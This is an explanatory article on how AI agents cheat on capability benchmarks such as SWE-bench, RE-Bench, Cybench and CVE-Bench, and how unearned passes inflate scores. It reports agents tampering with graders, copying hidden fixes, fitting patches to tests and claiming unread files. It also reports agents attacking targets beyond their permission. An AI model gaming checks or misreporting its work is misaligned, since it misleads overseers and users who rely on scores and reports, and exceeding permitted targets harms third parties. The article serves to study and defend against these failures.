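# Does cheating on evaluations overstate what AI models can do, and why are hard-to-verify tasks worse?

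## What a capability score claims, and what counts as cheating

A capability evaluation is a set of tasks that researchers use to estimate what an AI model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do. The best-known evaluations are public benchmarks, which have fixed tasks and a common scoring rule so that anyone can test a new model and compare its score with those of older models. Earlier benchmarks consisted mostly of questions with short answers. Many now test agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps, running programs, editing files and sometimes searching the web.

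AI companies, governments and forecasters all use capability scores. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets its capability thresholds for safety decisions, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was for a time a standard measure of that ability, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Governments run their own evaluations through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and CAISI expects the results to inform buyers' decisions about adopting a model. Forecasters rely heavily on one graph, from the independent evaluator METR, of how long a task AI can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calls that graph "Exhibit A" for the claim that capabilities are growing exponentially.

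### From a bug report to a score

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, which Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built from the history of 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They started with about 90,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project. They kept 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and came with at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it.

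For each task the model receives the text of the issue, usually a bug report or a feature request, and a copy of the project as it stood before the human fix. On average, the issue is 195 words long, the project has 438,000 lines of code, and the human fix changes about 33 of them. In 2023 the model saw a selection of files and wrote its answer in one go. An agent today works inside a harness, the software that provides the model's tools, files, network access, instructions and scoring during the test. The agent can search the project, run the code, read the error message and try again until it submits something or uses up its budget. The transcript is the record of the attempt, including the model's actions, their results and any visible reasoning. Transcripts are long, so evaluators often give them first to a monitor, which is a model or program that flags suspected cheating.

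The agent submits a patch, a file listing the lines to change. A verifier, meaning whatever decides whether an attempt succeeded, then checks it. The verifier here is a test suite, but on other tasks it may be an answer key, a judging model or a human reviewer. The scoring software applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the human fix, to see whether the bug is gone. It also runs tests that passed all along (a median of 51 per task), to see whether the patch broke anything else. All of these tests must pass. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes the official protocol as counting a partial fix the same as no fix. The model's copy of the project does not include the tests that arrived with the human fix. These are held-out tests, meaning tests of the same task that the model never sees while it works.

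A model's SWE-bench score is the percentage of tasks it resolves. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, scored 1.96%. OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

METR converts passes into a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR times human experts on most of its tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. A few passes on the longest tasks can therefore change the estimate a lot.

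### The two conditions behind the inference

When a model repairs a bug that a programmer already repaired years ago, its pass is useful only as evidence that it has the skill and will probably repair bugs that are still open. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) split the inference from pass to skill into two conditions. Outcome validity means that the verifier passes an attempt if and only if the attempt really succeeds at the task. Task validity means that a model can succeed at the task if and only if it has the skill.

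Both are equivalences, and only half of each bears on whether a score is too high. The verifier must accept only real solutions, and a real solution must have come from the skill being tested. (The other halves guard against scores that are too low, as when a faulty test rejects correct work.)

Outcome validity fails whenever a wrong patch gets through the tests. τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, gives a clearer example of task validity failing. Some of its tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should recognise this and refuse. Zhu and colleagues ran a trivial agent that returned only empty responses. The scoring counted it as successful on the impossible tasks because it had changed no tickets. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

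Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* that a score supports a claim about a skill only if the skill remains necessary for success. This is harder to guarantee as tests become more realistic. A candidate in a multiple-choice exam can do little except choose answers, but an agent with a command line and an internet connection can access many things that the test's designers never considered, some of which may let it pass without the skill.

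### Three definitions of cheating

AISI, METR and CAISI word their definitions of cheating differently. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a model cheats when it takes an out-of-scope or explicitly disallowed action to reach its goal through a shortcut or workaround that the task should not permit. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol defines cheating as any behaviour that improves the model's performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. CAISI's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines it as exploiting a "gap between what an evaluation task is intended to measure and its implementation" to solve the task in a way that undermines the measurement.

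None of these definitions always requires a broken rule. AISI's "out of scope" and METR's "bugs" both cover conduct that no instruction mentions. But breaking an explicit rule is enough to count as cheating for METR, and nearly enough for AISI, while for CAISI it doesn't settle the question by itself. This difference mattered for two sets of instructions that CAISI later corrected. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, CAISI had neglected to tell models not to look up solutions online, but it still classed doing so as cheating. On CVE-Bench, where the task is to exploit a known software vulnerability, the instructions forbade looking up any additional information about the vulnerability. Yet CAISI thought it reasonable for a model to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. A model that did this arguably broke an explicit rule, but its pass was still good evidence that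 it had the skill being tested.

AISI applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent", though its definition still includes a purpose, since the model acts to get something by a shortcut. METR's definition leaves out the model's state of mind. CAISI goes furthest and does not try to determine whether a model understood, or should have understood, that its solution was unwelcome. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, explains that this is because only the evaluator's intent matters for the validity of a measurement.

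AISI's and CAISI's cheating rates also differ in what they count, so they are not comparable. AISI reports how often models attempt to cheat, whether or not they succeed, while CAISI reports how often cheating produced a successful solution.

To cover all these cases, we can define cheating as trying to succeed through an action that the task forbids or was not meant to allow, whether or not the model intends to deceive. The related term "reward hacking" comes from training, where a model learns to score well by a strategy its developers did not want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) attributes both to the use of proxies such as benchmark scores and unit tests, because a model can do well on a proxy without doing what people want.

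"Cheating" describes what the model did, but interpreting a score also requires a description of the result. An *unearned pass* is an attempt that the verifier accepts even though the model did not do the intended task. The CVE-Bench model that broke an overly broad rule by downloading source code may have cheated, but it earned its pass. Models also often get unearned passes without cheating.

### Four things that resemble cheating

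**Answers in the training data.** Public benchmarks sit on the internet, and developers train models on text from the internet. A model may thus have met the fix before the test began. It takes no forbidden action during the test, and there may be nothing in the transcript for a monitor to flag. Shao and colleagues describe a task that asked for a sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts any list of a given length in order. The agent submitted the published optimum of 60 comparisons and received full marks. Its transcript contained no search for a network of its own, so the answer presumably came from memory. Jimenez and colleagues looked for signs of this problem in 2023 by comparing tasks from before and after the start of that year, and found little difference for most models. By February 2026 OpenAI judged SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" and stopped using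 it. (CAISI's phrase "solution contamination" refers to something else, a model finding the answer *during* the test.)

Whoever enters an agent on a public leaderboard usually supplies the harness, the software around the model, and can put the answers in it. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed one entry whose agent program contained encrypted solutions and another that had uploaded each task's tests folder, which its developer said was an accident. In both cases the advantage was in place before the model started, so the fault lies with the submitter. Terminal-Bench reserves the word "cheating" for submitters and calls the model's own shortcuts "reward hacking". An agent called ForgeCode falls between the two, because it begins by writing itself a file of instructions and several times downloaded the solution into that file. Terminal-Bench rescored those attempts to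 zero but did not list the entry as removed.

A patch can be an honest attempt, be wrong, and still pass. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task about replacing selected elements of a list, where one patch wrote new values into the list while still reading from it. This goes wrong if a program assigns a list to itself in reverse order, but the official tests only used two separate lists. In another task, a compressed file had to be smaller than an earlier one, and the patch cut off the end of the file, which made it smaller but no longer valid. Most people would call the list bug an oversight and the truncated file a cheat, but both passed because the tests checked less than the instructions required. Yao and colleagues wrote additional tests and found that 1,545 of 4,487 passing attempts (34.4%) violated some requirement. That figure includes both oversights and cheats,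 so it is not a cheating rate.

Counting every patch that behaves differently from the human fix as wrong would also be too strict, because a bug report leaves many details open. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that 29.6% of test-passing patches behave differently from the human fix on at least one newly generated test. Yao and colleagues note that the reviewers in that line of work could confirm only 28.6% of the divergent patches they examined as incorrect, and could not judge most of the others either way.

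Models give different answers on different tries, so a model can pass a task by luck. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A single pass on one of those mixed tasks is weak evidence that the model can do it reliably. METR therefore runs each task six times, and over many runs good and bad luck roughly cancel. Guessable answers are a worse problem, because guessing can only add passes and repeating the task doesn't remove that bias. Zhu and colleagues advise benchmark designers to choose answers too complex to guess and to make sure that an agent can't pass by listing every possibility. Whether guessing counts as cheating is partly a matter of judgement. When a model set out to break a cipher by trying all 65,536 possible 16-bit keys, METR (2025)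 labelled the attempt separately from reward hacking.

### Why intent matters for the model and not for the score

Suppose two models are asked to fix the same bug, and each installs a newer version of the project that already contains the fix. One treats this as ordinary good practice, while the other does it after concluding that the evaluator would object. Neither pass is evidence of bug-fixing skill, because neither model fixed the bug. An evaluator who accepted the first model's pass because its mistake was innocent would be crediting it with a skill it had not shown.

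The difference matters a lot to someone deciding whether to trust these models with real work. When METR (2026) assesses such incidents, it asks how far the agent *knowingly* went beyond the user's intended boundaries and what it did to conceal its actions. These questions are about what a model tends to do, so they apply even to a failed attempt that didn't affect the score. An innocent explanation is also possible, since AISI found that models sometimes described their cheating as allowed, possibly through genuine misunderstanding.

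Successful cheating often takes skill, particularly in hacking tests, where a model that breaks into the wrong machine has still shown some hacking skill. But the score is meant to measure a particular skill, and a clever way around the task does not show that the model could have completed it as intended.

An unearned pass doesn't show that the model was incapable of the task either, since a model that looked up a fix might have been able to write it. The number of unearned passes is therefore a separate quantity from the size of the error in the score. The *unearned share* is the fraction of all passes that are unearned, and an evaluator can estimate it by examining the passes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, similarly reports a "solve rate", which counts only tasks that the model passed without cheating, beside the pass rate. Neither figure measures how the model would have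 done without the shortcut. Measuring that requires a *sealed rerun*, the same test again with the known shortcuts closed. The *overstatement* is the original score minus the score on the sealed rerun. Shao and colleagues define essentially the same difference as the "Mislead gap", and add that without some defensible score for comparison, an auditor can establish that a shortcut was used but not how much it added to the score.

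## How models pass without doing the task

An evaluator can close a shortcut only after learning what it is. Most known shortcuts fall into four groups. A model can find the answer somewhere, interfere with the grader, fit its output to what the grader checks, or report work that nobody checks. The grader accepts each for a different reason, and some of these passes are better evidence of skill than others.

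### Finding the answer

Over one weekend, a training run of Laguna M.1, a model from the AI company Poolside, gained 20% on SWE-Bench Pro and reached about 64%. That score would have topped the leaderboard, above much bigger models. Adams, Patankar and Martin write in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that Poolside's evaluators immediately suspected a shortcut, because no other benchmark showed the same jump.

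As on the original SWE-bench, the agent works on a copy of a real project from before the fix. But the copy comes with the project's history in git, a program that logs every change. Unless someone removes them, that history includes all later changes up to the day the benchmark's designers copied the project, including the fix. In one transcript, the agent searches the history for a term from the task, finds a recent change that matches, and prints it in full, which gives it the reference solution.

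Poolside deleted the later history, so agents searched GitHub instead. Blocking GitHub was awkward because other parts of the harness needed it to install software, and reading a related project's code there is often legitimate. When GitHub was blocked, agents tried package registries, web archives and Bitbucket, another site that hosts code. Some of these searches failed. Models from outside Poolside also looked for answers online. When an agent running GPT-5.4 had to extract the moves of the text game *Zork* from a video, it searched a speedrunning site for the route.

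CAISI found similar cases when it reviewed its own logs. In Cybench's hacking puzzles, the solver has to find a secret string called a flag. GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough posted after the original competition, searched it for the flag's opening letters, and submitted what it found. On SWE-bench Verified, o3 (an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025) fetched the newest version of the code it was supposed to repair. Agents also found one Cybench solution without using the internet, because CAISI had accidentally left it in a configuration file. NIST notes that Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up answers on a site that hosts many benchmarks.

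The verifier is right in all of these cases, since the patch fixes the bug and the flag is correct. But the cases lack task validity, because a pass shows only that the model can search for a relevant fix, recognise it and apply it.

The line between cheating and legitimate work is not always clear, though. One Terminal-Bench task involved a path tracer, a program that renders images by following rays of light. The agent found a small path tracer published on its author's website and drew on it without copying it directly. Adams and colleagues do not dismiss this as cheating, because relating a new problem to a solved one is a large part of what software engineers do. An evaluator has to look at how much of the answer the model took from existing work, which a pass rate does not measure.

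Adams and colleagues do not report what their suspicious checkpoint scored after they closed the shortcuts, so the 20% jump is a reason to suspect a large overstatement but does not measure one.

### Altering or reading the grader

Scoring code often runs on the same machine as the agent or reads files the agent can edit, so the agent can change its score without improving its work.

In June 2025, METR reported cases, mostly involving o3, in which models modified tests or scoring code, or obtained the reference answers used to check their work. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, also lists manipulation of the evaluation timer among METR's findings.

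In one task from RE-Bench, METR's benchmark of machine learning research engineering, the model receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) and has to make the script run faster. The trained model's weights, the numbers that make it up, must stay close to a reference set. The scoring program times the script and compares the two sets of weights, so a script that just copies the reference weights matches them perfectly and finishes almost immediately. METR saw o3 cheat on this task in nearly every run.

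The scoring program accepts the copy because it measures only the time and the weights, and the copy scores very well on both. The pass shows that the model can read a scoring program and find a flaw in it, but it is no evidence that the model can speed up training, because no training took place.

Evaluators can block much of this by keeping the grader out of the agent's reach. For example, SWE-bench Verified restores its test files before grading. CAISI found five models editing those files to change the expected outputs or skip the failing tests, and none gained anything from it. More recent benchmarks also seem to resist tampering fairly well. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes deliberate attacks on the harness of Terminal-Bench 4.1. No attack on the test runner, the reward file or the output files succeeded, apart from a bypass involving Lean,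 a language for computer-checked proofs.

Reading the grader is harder to deal with than altering it. The agent changes no files, but it learns which requirements it can ignore because the grader doesn't enforce them.

### Fitting the output to the check

Even a grader that agents can't tamper with checks only certain things. CVE-Bench scores an exploit by its effect on the target server, such as a crash. In one task, the intended attack was a specially built request that would trap the server in an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead sent an endless stream of random data until the server stopped responding, and the scoring system recorded a success.

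Flooding a server requires no understanding of the vulnerability, so this pass is very weak evidence of the skill in question. Several models found similar bypasses, often on the same few tasks. Hamin and Edelman found successful cheating in 4.8% of CVE-Bench logs, compared with 0.3% on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified. These are lower bounds, since CAISI's monitor may have missed some cases.

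Models can also pass coding tasks without fixing the problem. One SWE-bench issue concerned an assertion, a line of code that stops the program if a condition is false. The assertion failed when certain keys and values overlapped, and the issue suggested removing the duplicates. OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the assertion instead, so the error disappeared and the tests passed, but the duplicates remained. CAISI found that o4-mini had passed five of 498 tasks in similar ways, and found no such passes from the four other models it checked.

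*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* attacked SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the benchmark, to see how many tasks would accept an answer fitted to the tests, and found a successful hack for 23 of 100 sampled tasks. One patch was supposed to rewrite any search query but consisted of a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests. Since the attacks were deliberate, the 23% describes how weak the tests are, not how often models exploit them. The paper also replayed 142 real passes from leaderboard entries on Terminal-Bench 2, and judging models found only four of them (2.8%) to be wrong. The two percentages are not directly comparable because they come from different benchmarks.

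Performance tasks are especially easy to cheat on because the model has to make code faster on some workload and can often work out what that workload is. GSO (General Software Optimization) tests whether models can speed up real codebases. A patch passes if it preserves correct behaviour and achieves at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. Shetty and Jain (2025) gave GPT-5 the tests, the expert's patch and the model's patch, asked it several times whether the model's patch was a hack, and took the majority verdict. On average, GPT-5 classified 30% of a model's solutions as hacks. Some stored the results of earlier calls so that repeated calls returned almost instantly. Others were suited only to the tested inputs, or deleted features to save time.

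The correctness tests caught some of these hacks, but 18% of all attempts were hacks that passed. The speed requirement then removed many of those, because crude tricks rarely came close to the expert's speedup, so the effect on the GSO score must be smaller than the 18% suggests. A solution fitted to the benchmark can also contain much real work. Storing earlier results is a standard optimisation, and whether it counts as a hack here depends on whether real users repeat their calls as often as the benchmark does.

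### Claiming work that nobody checks

Sometimes the verifier checks only the model's own account of what it did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes a data-entry task in which the model reads several files, does the task described in each, and saves its answers. One file, which should have contained an article to summarise, was empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed this and opened the scoring script, which checked only that each answer existed and had the right format. The model then made up a summary of the missing article.

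This pass shows that the model can produce text in the required format, but not that it can summarise, since there was nothing to summarise. When the researchers told models to skip any task they couldn't solve, the rate of invented answers fell below 3% for every model except Grok 4, where it fell to 7%. Much of the fabrication seems to have come from an instruction that gave the models no honest way to finish.

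Real work includes long files that take effort to read, and agents may skip files without saying so. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 frontier agents by asking them to review collections of code or text, then comparing each agent's final report with its transcript. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent did not open some of the files. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. So in roughly half of all runs, the final report did not disclose that the agent had skipped files.

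The researchers had planted defects in the material, and runs that overclaimed missed them almost twice as often as runs that touched every file. A reader with only the final report could not tell which kind of run produced it, and neither could a verifier that grades the report on clarity or apparent thoroughness.

### Why one model cheats more on some tests than on others

METR found that o3 cheated in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and in about 30% of those on RE-Bench. The model was the same, so the difference must come from the tests or from how METR ran them.

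METR offered a few possible reasons. On RE-Bench the model could see the whole scoring function, which makes it easier to bypass and may also suggest cheating to the model. The RE-Bench tasks may be harder, which leaves a model with fewer honest ways to score well. METR also used different scaffolding, the part of the harness that turns a language model into an agent. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time for o3, so the 30% can't be attributed to any one of them. The invented summary lends some support to the first explanation, since Claude Sonnet 3.7 fabricated its answer after reading the script. It makes little sense to give a model's cheating rate without naming the test. For GPT-5, METR later counted 18 cheating runs out of 789 across both benchmarks, or 2.3%. *EvilGenie* (2025) compares this with the 0.7% it measured for the same model on its own unambiguous coding problems.

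METR tested whether o3 cheated because it misunderstood what METR wanted. Adding instructions to the prompt, including requests not to cheat, made almost no difference. Presenting the task as part of research on Alzheimer's disease did not help either.

A small later replication ran o3 on the fine-tuning task ten times with each prompt wording. With the original prompt, a judging model classed all ten runs as cheating. Adding a sentence that told the model to train its own weights and not copy the reference made no difference, and neither did a full rewrite of the prompt that repeated the prohibition. When the prompt warned that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, only three of the ten runs cheated. That drop is unlikely to be chance, even in samples this small. But it comes from one model on one task, and only one of several wordings worked, so the same warning can't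 be assumed to work elsewhere.

Other models respond better to plain instructions. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models in each of their eight settings not to use the specific exploit available there. The exploit rate fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. It fell almost to zero in a setting where models could log invalid sales to reach a quota, but only slightly on coding problems. Poolside's agents also cheated less, but did not stop entirely, after Poolside forbade them to use online solutions or copy from the project's history. Evaluators can only forbid exploits they think of, so these results probably overstate how well such instructions work.

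Clear instructions are still worth having, because if a model copies a fix after the prompt has forbidden it, we can rule out an ambiguous task as the reason.

### How training can teach the habit

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks. The model attempts each task many times, and training makes the behaviour behind the high scores more likely. Training reinforces a shortcut as much as an honest solution if both earn the same score, and favours the shortcut if it succeeds more often. The model can then use the same shortcut in an evaluation with a similar automatic grader.

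Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues looked for this effect in four pairs of openly available models. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by training the first further, using methods that included reinforcement learning and data that included mathematics and coding problems. In all four pairs, the second model exploited its tasks more often than the first, from 32% to 170% more often. The smallest increase was in the OLMo pair, whose first model had already learned from the written reasoning of other reasoning models. In the other three pairs, the increase was at least 56%. The exploit rate rose by an average of 301% on coding tasks and 43% on other tasks, as one would expect if models carry over habits from training that consisted largely of coding.

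One explanation for part of the increase is that some earlier models struggled to make any progress on the more complicated tasks, so they never got as far as an exploit. The researchers had no access to frontier companies' training runs, so they could not tell whether models had learned particular exploits there or whether training in reasoning makes models more inclined to look for exploits in general. Longer reasoning at test time had only a weak effect. All six models tested exploited more at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them.

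*EvalSafetyGap* reports a wider gap between another pair of related models on a tool-use benchmark. DeepSeek-V3 exploited the benchmark in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained from V3 using reinforcement learning, exploited it in 13.9%.

*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of loopholes than comparisons between finished models, whose training differs in other ways too. Its experiment ran reinforcement learning for 160 steps, either leaving the faulty tasks alone or repairing them during training. Hacks averaged about 37% of attempts without repairs and 0.3% or less with them. On held-out tasks that still had their loopholes, the model trained without repairs genuinely solved 9.5%, while the models trained with repairs solved 19% to 20%. The loopholes added false passes and also seem to have kept the model from gaining about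 half of the real skill it could have gained, presumably because attempts that ended in a hack taught it little about the task.

This is fairly good evidence that models learn to cheat from faulty training tasks, at least in one setup. Whether they learn something broader is less certain. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model could cheat on an evaluation unlike anything in its training, and fixing individual tasks might not prevent this. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour, but warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

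### Rates in current models

The widest recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a security company that tests AI models. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over the scenarios. In December 2026 the rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 8.0% to 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

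Small differences in this ranking mean little, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The large differences are real, and they make it hard to argue that every capable agent must cheat often. The tracker also defines cheating broadly, so it counts some bad conduct that doesn't directly affect whether a benchmark score is too high. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

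OpenAI built a narrower test after its agents broke out of a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. OpenAI was testing its own models on tasks chosen to tempt them, so 48% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheats in general. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model tested in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity evaluations made some attempt to cheat, and that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs.

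These rates don't measure how much cheating overstates what models can do, partly because many attempts to cheat fail. Cybench is an extreme case. Every model that CAISI examined for this behaviour tried at least once to guess a flag from the wording of the puzzle, and some did so in most of their attempts. None of the guesses was right, so the guessing didn't raise any model's score.

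## How cheated passes change a score

Cheating raises a score only when the verifier accepts the result and the model would otherwise have failed. Copying a bug fix doesn't raise the score if the model would have written a working fix itself. So the error in a score depends on both the model's ability and how often it cheats.

### The basic formula

Suppose a model can genuinely solve a share c of the tasks in a test, and does so honestly whenever it can. On each of the other tasks it gets an unearned pass with probability f. Its score S is then:

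S = c + (1 − c)f

The probability f depends on how often the model tries a shortcut and how often the shortcut works. For flag-guessing on Cybench, f was zero no matter how often the models guessed. The probability also includes cases where a weak verifier passes honest but wrong work.

If the evaluation is rerun with every shortcut closed, the score falls from S to c, so the original score was overstated by (1 − c)f. Dividing that amount by S gives the unearned share of the original score.

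Suppose two models each pass by cheating on 10% of the tasks they can't solve (f = 0.1). The strong model solves 80% of tasks legitimately (c = 0.8) and scores 82%, an overstatement of two percentage points, and about 2% of its passes are unearned. The weak model solves 10% legitimately (c = 0.1) and scores 19%, an overstatement of nine points, and 47% of its passes are unearned. The weak model's score is overstated more because it has far more unsolved tasks to cheat on.

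Unearned passes therefore do the most damage on new and difficult benchmarks, where honest scores are low. Claude 2 led SWE-bench in 2023 with 1.96%. If f had been just 1%, about half of its passes would have been unearned. (There is no evidence that this happened. The point is that a score of 2% can't tell us whether it did.)

Cheated passes also distort comparisons between models. If two models have the same f, the better one still scores higher, though the gap between them shrinks slightly. But cheating rates vary widely, as Gray Swan's range of 0.8% to 62.8% suggests. Suppose model A can solve 30% of the tasks and has an f of 2%, while model B can solve 25% and has an f of 15%. A scores 31% and B scores 36%, so the leaderboard ranks them in the wrong order.

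The same thing can happen over time. If a company's models stay at c = 0.2 while f rises from 2% to 20%, their score climbs from 22% to 36%. On a graph this looks like rapid progress, although the models have only become better at getting past the verifier.

In the formula, f is the rate of unearned passes on tasks the model would otherwise fail. A cheating rate averaged over a whole test usually won't work as f, because it may be much lower. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to. Suppose a model solves the easy half of a test, solves none of the hard half, and gets unearned passes on a fifth of the hard tasks. It cheats on 10% of all tasks. Using 10% as f predicts a score of 55%, but the actual score is 60%.

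### Repeated attempts

Evaluators often let a model try each task several times, and the effect of cheated passes on the score depends on how they combine the results. If they average the results, extra attempts don't change the expected overstatement.

Some scores instead count a task as solved if any attempt passes, so every extra attempt is another chance for an unearned pass. With f = 0.1, the chance of no unearned pass in ten attempts is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so a model gets at least one 65% of the time. The weak model from before, which can really solve 10% of the tasks, would now score 69%, and 85% of the tasks it appeared to solve would be unearned passes.

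This calculation treats the ten attempts as independent, which they probably aren't. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's public data on 26 models and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same result. The figure would be about 60% if attempts were independent and the chance of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, so results seem to depend a lot on the particular task.

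Those data cover success and failure rather than cheating, but loopholes also belong to particular tasks, so cheating probably clusters in the same way. We saw that o3 cheated on RE-Bench's fine-tuning task in nearly every run. In the most extreme case, a model always exploits a loophole in 10% of the tasks and never cheats on the others, so ten attempts produce no more falsely solved tasks than one. If f averages 10%, the share of tasks falsely solved at least once in ten attempts is between 10% and 65%, and stronger clustering brings it closer to 10%.

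### When the model could have passed honestly

So far the model has cheated only where it would have failed. Real models may also take a shortcut because it is quicker, or because training has made it a habit.

Suppose the strong model, with c = 0.8, cheats successfully on a random tenth of the tasks without first trying to do them properly. On 100 tasks, it gets ten cheated passes and honestly solves 72 of the other 90. Its score is still 82%, and a sealed rerun would still give 80%, so the overstatement is still two points. But the unearned share rises from 2% to 12%, because it now includes eight tasks the model could have solved without cheating.

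This is why an evaluator can only set limits on a model's honest score, and can't find it by subtracting the cheated passes. If S is the measured score and u is the share of passes that were unearned, the honest score is at least S(1 − u), in case the model would have failed every task it passed unfairly, and at most S, in case it would have passed all of them honestly. For the strong model that cheats at random, the limits are 72% and 82%, and its honest score is 80%.

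The missing quantity is the fraction of unearned passes that the model would have earned without the shortcut. Calling it g, we can write:

honest score = S(1 − u) + gSu

A "solve rate" that drops the cheated passes, like the one Kouremetis reports, is the case where g = 0. It is a lower limit on the model's ability, sometimes far below the actual level.

The limits are most useful when cheating is rare. METR counted cheating in 18 of 789 GPT-5 runs. Even if all 18 passed and GPT-5 would have failed all of them without cheating, its average success rate over the 789 runs would be only 2.3 percentage points too high.

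The limits also depend on every earned pass surviving when the shortcuts are closed. That may not happen if closing them removes something legitimate too. For example, cutting off the internet stops a model from looking up the fix, but also from reading the documentation.

Failures also have to remain failures. An agent can fail a task it could have done because it used most of its budget on an exploit that didn't work. If it had been told at the start that the exploit was closed, it might have passed, and the honest score could then be higher than S.

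Finally, u has to be accurate. If a monitor misses some of the cheating, the lower limit is too high, though evaluators can correct for this if they know how often the monitor errs.

### Three ways to score a caught cheat

An evaluator who catches a model cheating has to decide how to score the cheated passes. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, with 40 genuine passes, 20 cheated passes and 40 failures. Counting the cheated passes as failures gives a score of 40%. Counting them as successes gives 60%. Discarding them leaves 80 attempts, of which 40 passed, so the score is 50%.

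Each choice assumes a value for g. Counting cheats as failures is right if the model cheated only on tasks it couldn't do without cheating, and counting them as successes is right if it cheated only on tasks it could. Discarding them is right if it would have passed the 20 cheated tasks at the same rate as the other 80, which we should expect if it cheats at random.

**Counting cheats as failures** is METR's standard method. The argument for it is that the model didn't do the work within the task's limits, and a score shouldn't give credit for a skill nobody saw. The method is also roughly right for tasks far beyond what the model can do without cheating, because it would almost certainly have failed them anyway.

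Scoring cheated passes as zero can understate what a model is able to do. A model that copies an answer it could have worked out gets the same score as a model that couldn't solve the task. If two models are equally skilled but one cheats more, they will get different scores, so the score reflects both ability and the tendency to cheat. This may not matter much to a company choosing a coding assistant, since a model that cheats is less useful to it. It is a more serious problem for an evaluator testing for dangerous capabilities, because a capable model could score below the danger threshold just by cheating often.

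**Counting cheats as successes** is the cautious choice because it avoids that mistake. It also gives credit for the skill that cheating often takes. A model that can exploit a flaw in an unfamiliar scoring program can probably do other difficult things.

But the exploit may be far easier than the task. Suppose a task takes a skilled person 16 hours, and the model passes by finding an answer file that the same person could have found in 20 minutes. Counting this as a success credits the model with a 16-hour task for work that would take the person 20 minutes. To measure how well models find exploits, we should set exploits as separate tasks with their own difficulty ratings.

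**Discarding the cheats** is fair only if the cheated tasks resemble the rest. Suppose 50 of the 100 attempts were at easy tasks, with 35 genuine passes and 15 failures. The other 50 were at hard tasks, with 5 genuine passes, 20 cheated passes and 25 failures. The totals are the same as before, so discarding the cheats still gives 50%.

When the model didn't cheat on the hard tasks, however, it passed only 5 times out of 30. At that rate, it would have passed about 3 of the 20 attempts it cheated on, so its score without cheating would have been about 43%. Discarding the cheated attempts overstates the score because it removes 20 hard attempts and no easy ones, which makes the test easier.

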